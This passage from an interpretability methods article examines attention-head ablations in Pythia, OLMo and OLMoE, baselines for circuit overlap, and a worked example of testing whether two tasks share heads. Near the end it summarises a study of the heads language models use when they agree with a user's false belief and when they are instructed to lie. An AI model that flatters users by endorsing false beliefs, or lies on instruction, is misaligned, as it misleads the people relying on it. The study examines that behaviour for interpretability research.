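Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, avoided the problem with MLPs by removing only attention heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it has 64 smaller networks in place of each MLP, and eight of them process any given token. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding. A variable-binding prompt might read "Ann lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Ann lives in", where the answer is "Paris".

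Xu selected heads by where they attend. For name movers, Xu divided each head's attention to the right name by its attention to the repeated name, both measured from the last position. Xu then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with averages and recorded how often the right name was still the model's top prediction. For comparison, Xu did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the change in accuracy on the name task in percentage points. Where Xu reports an average over ten random sets, it is in brackets.

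| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Heads that attend like name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Heads that attend like inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |

The heads that look like name movers clearly matter in OLMoE. In OLMo, removing them lowers performance more than removing random heads does on average, but the difference is less than one standard deviation of the random results. Pythia does slightly better without them. Xu concludes that Pythia's previous-token heads have already done the important computation and that the later heads only attend to the name once the answer is available.

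However, another of Xu's results suggests a backup mechanism. Removing the inhibition-like heads in Pythia causes a drop of 33 points, but removing them together with the name-mover-like heads causes a drop of 53. The logit difference also falls from 4.00 to −0.47, so the repeated name now gets the higher logit. The name-mover-like heads therefore seem to contribute when the inhibition-like heads are missing. As in GPT-2 Small, a small effect from removing one group doesn't prove that the intact model doesn't use it.

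Xu's selection method also ignores what the heads write, and Xu reports no copy scores. Selecting heads by attention alone can mislead. For variable binding in Pythia, removing the five heads whose attention best matched the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and removing any one of the five improved performance.

Accuracy can be misleading too. OLMoE ranks the right name above the repeated one in 99.6% of prompts, but ranks it first overall in only 58.6%, because words such as "the" often come first. The 26-point accuracy gain from removing previous-token heads must come mostly from names outranking such words, rather than from a better choice between names. Removing OLMoE's inhibition-like heads leaves accuracy almost unchanged but lowers the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu recommends reporting both accuracy and logit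 difference.

In three of OLMoE's four tasks, the previous-token heads have the largest effect on accuracy. Removing them lowers accuracy by 57.6 points on sequences and 37.6 on variable binding, compared with 1.7 and 9.2 for the heads selected for each task. On greater-than, the gap is small, at 6.0 points against 4.6, and the order reverses when Xu measures the logit difference. The previous-token group also has a slight advantage in the comparison because it has eight heads rather than five. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally build other tasks on previous-token heads, but this is still a guess because the study includes only one such model.

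Xu emphasises that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model depend most on the same type of head to a similar degree. This standard is strict, because it counts OLMo and OLMoE as different on variable binding even though both depend most on previous-token heads. Losing those heads lowers performance by 32 points in OLMo and 37.6 in OLMoE.

In Xu's lists for OLMo, head 12.8 is among the top five name-mover-like heads and ranks first for greater-than. Removing it alone lowers accuracy on variable binding by 10 points. Head 12.9 scores even higher as a name mover, but removing it raises accuracy on variable binding by 13 points. So two heads that look alike in the name task can have opposite effects in another task that involves copying a word. Xu did not test whether either head writes the same thing in both tasks.

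Xu's results should also be treated with caution, because they come from a single-author preprint whose baseline for GPT-2 Small conflicts with other measurements. Xu reports that this model prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, report 98.8% and 99.6% for the two possible orders of the names. Xu checked that every word was a single token for the three larger models but mentions no such check for GPT-2. If GPT-2's tokeniser split some of the names, that might explain part of the difference. The error may affect only GPT-2 Small, which plays no further part in the study, but the other figures need independent confirmation.

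### How much do two versions of one task share?

The overlap between two tasks is easier to judge if we know how much two versions of one task overlap. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks and compared 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The variants of the name task include sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y".

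They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on the other variant in the pair by measuring how much of the model's logit difference remained with only the circuit intact. They also calculated the Jaccard index for the top 5% of edges, the connections between components.

| Result of exchanging the circuits | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
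| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Even when both circuits work on both variants, they typically share only about half of their combined edges, so a similar overlap between circuits for two different tasks would not be low. Overlap also poorly predicts whether circuits are interchangeable, since it is almost the same whether both circuits transfer or only one does.

The overlap can fall further when the variants differ more. In one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of eight objects in eight boxes and had to name the object in one of them. Circuits for neighbouring places in the list had an index of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and last places. The circuit for the first place retained 93% of the logit difference on prompts about that place but only 27% on prompts about the last.

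These figures can't serve as a direct baseline for the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, because that figure counts heads, not edges. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently, so overlap in edges will often be lower. A baseline for heads requires comparing the heads in circuits for variants of the same task.

A circuit for one task may also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for a single circuit in Llama on an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit they found preserved 92% of the logit difference on addition and 70% on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks depend on different mechanisms. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to the circuits for both tasks, 15% only to the addition circuit, and 55% only to the box circuit. Nobody could tell from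 the mixed circuit's high scores alone that it combined two mechanisms.

The same could happen within the name task. In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of name-task variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. If a name circuit combines two mechanisms, a colour circuit might overlap with only one of them. Comparing the circuits for separate variants would show this.

### A worked overlap test

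Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses the same heads to copy names and colours. The model has 20 layers, each with 20 heads and one MLP. The researcher finds a circuit for each task, using the same method, settings and number of prompts. Each circuit contains 20 heads and 10 MLPs, and the two share nine heads and seven MLPs. Counting heads and MLPs together, the Jaccard index is 16/44, or 0.36.

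The researcher should first separate the heads from the MLPs. Two random sets of 10 MLPs drawn from 20 would share five on average, and at least seven about 9% of the time, so the seven shared MLPs are weak evidence. For the heads alone, the index is 9/31, or 0.29. The circuits would share 20 × 20/400 = 1 head by chance, by the same calculation as for GPT-2 Medium, so the observed nine looks impressive.

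However, this calculation ignores layers, and searches for two copying tasks tend to pick heads from the same ones. A better estimate adds up the expected overlap in each layer:

expected overlap = Σ_l a_l b_l / h.

Here a_l and b_l are the numbers of heads that the two circuits have in layer l, and h is the number of heads per layer. If both circuits have four heads in each of the same five layers, the sum is 5 × (4 × 4/20) = 4. Choosing heads at random within those layers would produce an overlap of at least nine about once in 200 attempts. An overlap of nine is therefore still unlikely to be chance, but it is a little over twice the expected value rather than nine times.

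*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), also a single-author preprint, applies these controls. Pandey tested whether a model uses the same heads when it agrees with a user's false belief and when it evaluates a false statement. Heads were ranked by how much their outputs differed between true and false versions of each prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with 15²/208 ≈ 1.1 expected by chance. Pandey then compared the overlaps with those between random sets of heads that had the same distribution over layers. In all eight models tested this way, the probability of a random overlap as large as the observed one was below one in 10,000.

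Pandey also compared the heads with those for judging sentiment and identifying a topic. The overlap for these unrelated tasks was still four to seven times chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involved judging correctness. This weakens some of Pandey's other results, because some of the other overlaps are no larger. The heads used when the models were instructed to lie overlapped with those for agreeing with false beliefs at 5.5 times chance in Gemma-2-2B and 7.0 times in Gemma-2-9B. However, Pandey has separate evidence from path patching that the connections between heads have similar effects in these tasks.

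The ratio to chance also depends on the size of the model. If two tasks had identical top heads, the ratio would be about 14 for Gemma-2-2B, with 15 top heads, and about 71 for a model with 72 top heads out of 5,120. Pandey therefore also reports the fraction of top heads shared, which ranges from 40% to 87% across the main group of twelve models.

In the invented example, the researcher might use judging film reviews as the unrelated task. Suppose its circuit also has 20 heads, including five of the nine that the name and colour tasks share. Those five may be needed for almost any task. They could still be movers, since judging a review also requires bringing information to the last position, but their overlap isn't evidence of a mechanism specific to copying. The other four shared heads are better candidates for such a mechanism.

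The researcher also needs to know how much overlap to expect if the two tasks used the same mechanism. If the circuits for two variants of the name task share 14 of their 20 heads, 14 is a more realistic upper limit than 20, and the nine heads shared by names and colours would be a substantial overlap. Repeating the search with a second attribution method would show whether the four candidates depend on the method.

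Finally, the researcher removes the four candidates and measures all three tasks. For comparison, the researcher removes many random sets of four heads from the same layers, chosen from outside the three circuits. The results might look like this:

| Task | Intact model | Without the four candidates | Without four random heads | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a name | 96% | 61% | 92% | 31 points |
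| Copy a colour | 90% | 64% | 87% | 23 points |
| Judge a review | 88% | 85% | 86% | 1 point |

This would be good evidence that the four heads matter for both copying tasks but aren't equally important for everything. If accuracy on reviews had also fallen by 25 points more than in the random comparison, the heads would seem to be generally important. Small losses on all three tasks would be harder to interpret, because backup heads might have taken over the copying. The researcher would then need path patching.

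The comparison needs more than one random set of heads. In OLMo's sequence task, all five heads that Xu had selected were in the first layer, and removing them lowered the score by 81 points. Removing five other heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from damaging the first layer, and a single random set could have made the selected heads look either vital or ordinary. Removing heads with large outputs may also do more damage, so Pandey added a comparison with random heads whose output weights were the same size.
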